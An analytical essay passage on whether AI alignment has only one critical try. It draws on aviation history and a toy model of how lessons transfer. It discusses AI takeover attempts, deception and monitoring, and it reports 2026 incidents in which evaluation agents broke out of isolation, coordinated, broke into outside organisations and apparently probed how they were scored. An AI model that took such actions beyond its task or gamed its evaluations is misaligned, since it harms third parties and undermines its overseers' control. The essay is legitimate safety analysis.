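Kokotajlo also says developers can make an attempt less of a first try by testing the system in conditions very close to those it will meet, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring so that one failure isn't catastrophic. He places much of his remaining hope in tools for looking inside models, which developers could use to catch a failure before it becomes permanent. Another participant replied that a company that found a fault this way would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would overtake it.

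Someone else in the discussion asked whether an AI system attempting a takeover would also have only one try. It might, if people noticed the attempt and shut the system down. But if people missed a failed attempt or couldn't trace it, the system could try again, whereas people who had lost control for good could not. A system might also make an early attempt with poor odds because it expected a stronger successor to replace it. The attempt would give people a warning while they could still respond, but it would not show how a later system would act when it was almost certain to win.

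### Anything or enough

In 2022, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of moving between the claim that developers have to succeed on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thought only the first was true, and he expected developers to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks, who later led the auditing game with the planted objective, commented that talk of a first critical try plays down the importance of trial and error beforehand. He added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

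Yudkowsky's defenders replied in 2026 that he had never denied that earlier attempts teach something. He doubts that they teach enough. Others answered that the remaining disagreement is about how far lessons from weaker systems hold for dangerous ones, and that his essay gives no way to measure this. Marks agreed, and now says that there will be critical tries but that work with weaker systems can substantially change the chance of catastrophe. How much it changes depends on how long developers have with those systems, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. This seems the right way to describe the dispute, and it means that lists of lost space probes or successful experiments can't settle it.

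Carlsmith's hopeful example is the moon landing. He says people do sometimes succeed at something very difficult on the first attempt, usually because they have practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 flew most of the same mission and turned back above the lunar surface, whereas Mars Observer had no such rehearsal.

An exercise in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* works the same way. Participants watch someone set up a toy-car ramp and have to place a cup on the floor where a metal ball will land after rolling off the end. They may measure anything, stop the ball at the bottom of the ramp or throw it through the air, but they get only one complete run. Most people fail, and the organisers say that the few who succeed aren't just lucky, because they approach the problem differently. But the ball obeys the same laws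 in the partial runs as in the complete one, and being watched can't change how it behaves.

The record of small satellites shows how much it helps to repeat what has already worked. According to a former aerospace engineer who joined the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, about half of the cubesats (small satellites built from standard parts) launched up to 2009 either never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 per cent. The engineer thinks much of this improvement came from companies launching many copies of one design, and from universities buying parts that had already flown. If so, new teams were repeating other people's successes more than they were succeeding on a first try.

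Gradual progress helps only if the earlier steps can reveal the fault. Another participant imagined people who worry that a nuclear weapon of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. They can test one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and survive both tests without learning whether the full-size weapon is safe.

Another reply, *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, says that engineers don't have to build the same bridge 100 times before one stays up. It argues that even people who expect an AI takeover usually want to halt research only until certain conditions are met, such as a detailed understanding of how neural networks work. Developers could presumably meet those conditions without building a dangerous system, so their first critical try need not be their first attempt at a method. This is reasonable if theory can replace trials, as structural theory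 does for bridges, but nobody yet has a comparable theory for neural networks.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* tries to put a number on the hope. It imagines an unusually careful project, free of political and commercial pressure, that starts with a roughly human-level AI system trained to accept correction and improves it bit by bit. The essay gives a 25 per cent chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, 50 per cent that deception does, and 70 per cent that confusion about the goal does. If these dangers are independent, the project succeeds with a probability of

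0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 11 per cent.

The essay presents this as thinking aloud, and as the optimistic side of its argument with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sure such a project would fail. Wentworth objects that people who can't observe what they care about often measure something else and misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks they may not even know whether a result should make them more or less confident. If he is right, developers could make many survivable attempts and still learn the wrong lesson.

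### What the Wright brothers could test on the ground

The invention of the aeroplane has become a test case in this dispute because its inventors also had to avoid a fatal mistake. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer of gliding, made many successful flights before he lost control of his glider, fell and broke his neck. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* recounts that the news of his death led Wilbur and Orville Wright to take up the problem of flight. They decided that control was the most important thing to solve.

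The Wright brothers began with a kite. Hackaday's *The Wright Flyer Engineering and Iterating* (2017) describes how they added a few features at a time, tested each one and discarded some. When the published data on wing shapes turned out to be wrong, they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements.

In one account, the Wrights' work was a victory for trial and error. Existing theory was insufficient and often wrong, so they could not have solved the problem of control without building and testing an aeroplane. According to a reply, this is technically true but misleading. Flying a machine they could not control was so dangerous that the Wrights had to get most of their information from kites, birds, the wind tunnel and separate tests of parts. In the reply, this leads to the question of what the equivalent of a wind tunnel would be for AI.

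The Wright brothers relied heavily on experiments, but few of those experiments put a life at risk. Their results from small wings in a wind tunnel carried over well to full-size wings because air flows around both in much the same way, and the brothers could correct for the difference. AI developers who plant a motive in a small model and then look for it are running a similar kind of test, but they don't yet know how to correct for the difference between that model and a much more capable one.

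The Wrights' preparation did not prevent fatal accidents either. In 1908, a crash during a demonstration for the US Army killed Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, a passenger. The Engines of Our Ingenuity reports that the brothers traced the accident to stress fractures that had made a propeller fail, and they redesigned the aircraft. The Army made its aviators wear protective headgear. Even so, aviators often had to learn the same lesson several times before designers removed the danger, and many young airmen died.

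Lilienthal's fall ended his own attempts at flight, but others kept trying after it and after every later crash. Braman's *History of System Safety* (2018) describes the old method as flying an aircraft until it crashed, fixing it and flying again. This "fly-fix-fly" approach was inadequate for systems that had to be safe the first time, so engineers developed ways to look for hazards beforehand. Flight Safety Australia's *100 things that make safer skies* adds that the nuclear and oil industries can't rely on learning from accidents, because a single one can be catastrophic. If AI does have a critical try, developers can prepare for it as the Wrights prepared to fly, but they can't learn from failing it as aviation learned from crashes.

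### A toy model of transfer

A simple model shows how much depends on transfer, the degree to which lessons from survivable attempts hold in the critical try. None of the writers above proposed this model, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a very capable AI system could fail in 20 independent ways. Each has a probability t of having come to light in earlier attempts and received a fix that still works in the critical try. Any fault that remains proves fatal with probability 0.5. The system gets past one possible fault with probability 1 − 0.5(1 − t), so it gets past all 20 with probability

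success = (1 − 0.5(1 − t))²⁰.

If t is 0.5, the chance of success is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent if t is 0.95 and to 90 per cent if t is 0.99. The table also gives the chance of success with only five possible faults, and with 20 faults that are each less likely to be fatal.

| Chance that each fault is found and fixed | 20 faults, each 50 per cent fatal | 5 faults, each 50 per cent fatal | 20 faults, each 10 per cent fatal |
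|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.3 per cent | 24 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 0.8 | 12 per cent | 59 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 0.95 | 60 per cent | 88 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 0.99 | 90 per cent | 98 per cent | 98 per cent |

Someone who believes Yudkowsky's guess that half of the problems first appear late, and that developers can't make them appear earlier, should use a t of at most 0.5. Success is then almost hopeless in the first column, even though developers have learned a great deal. Someone who thinks t is 0.95 has good reason to be hopeful, even though on average one of the 20 faults still gets through. Both could watch the same experiments succeed and disagree only about the last few faults.

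Developers can also improve their chances by making the remaining faults less likely to be fatal. With 20 faults and a t of 0.5, reducing the chance that each remaining fault is fatal from 50 to 10 per cent raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 36 per cent. Raising t to 0.9 would have the same effect. This is the argument for Kokotajlo's layers of monitoring and for Carlsmith's advice to keep any one system from becoming strong enough to take over.

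The model's weakest assumption is that the faults are independent. If they all have one cause, developers fix either all of them or none, and either all of them prove fatal or none do. The chance of success when t is 0.5 is then 75 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. A single bad motive might well produce many kinds of bad behaviour, and correcting it would then remove them all, but a single blind spot in the tests could also leave them all in place.

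Nobody can observe t before the critical try, because developers know how many faults they have found but not how many exist. They could estimate part of it by having two teams search separately. If each team finds ten faults and eight are the same, there are probably about 12.5 faults (10 × 10 ÷ 8) that such teams can find, and together they have found 12. But the estimate leaves out the faults that the argument is about, which appear only in a stronger system.

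Finding a fault is also not enough, because someone must then fix it. A participant in the 2026 discussion says that at least two people had calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. A technical solution existed, but the authorities considered it too expensive for such a risk. Instead, they relied on the operating manual to forbid those conditions, although the operators had no display of the value they needed to follow it.

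### The break-ins of 2026

Recent failures at AI companies give some evidence about how well developers learn from attempts they survive. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

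METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. The failure of the isolation is directly relevant to Carlsmith's second situation, for which he suggested cutting off communication between AI systems to prevent them from coordinating.

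Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations the company had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It also stopped some of its training with rewards for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

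Even so, on 20 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, a model that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and by 25 September had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) linked the pause to other incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

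OpenAI had clearly become better at noticing such a failure. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and the victim disclosed the attack first. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes. The two events differ too much in scale for an exact comparison, but Christiano and Marks predicted this kind of learning from early, clumsy failures.

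Prevention improved less. The July agents were in an evaluation and the September agent was in a training run, so OpenAI may have fixed one weakness and then run into another. If so, what it learned in one part of the company did not fully protect another part ten weeks later, even though the systems were probably much more alike than today's models and a superintelligence would be. That is a reason to doubt that t is already close to 0.95 for this kind of failure, though two incidents are far too few to estimate t.

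The July attack was over before OpenAI knew who was behind it, so the company's response did not make it survivable either. The outcome depended more on the agents' goal, which was apparently to get information about a test, and on their capabilities. Faster alarms would help much less against a system that could do permanent damage in 15 minutes or keep the alarm from going off.
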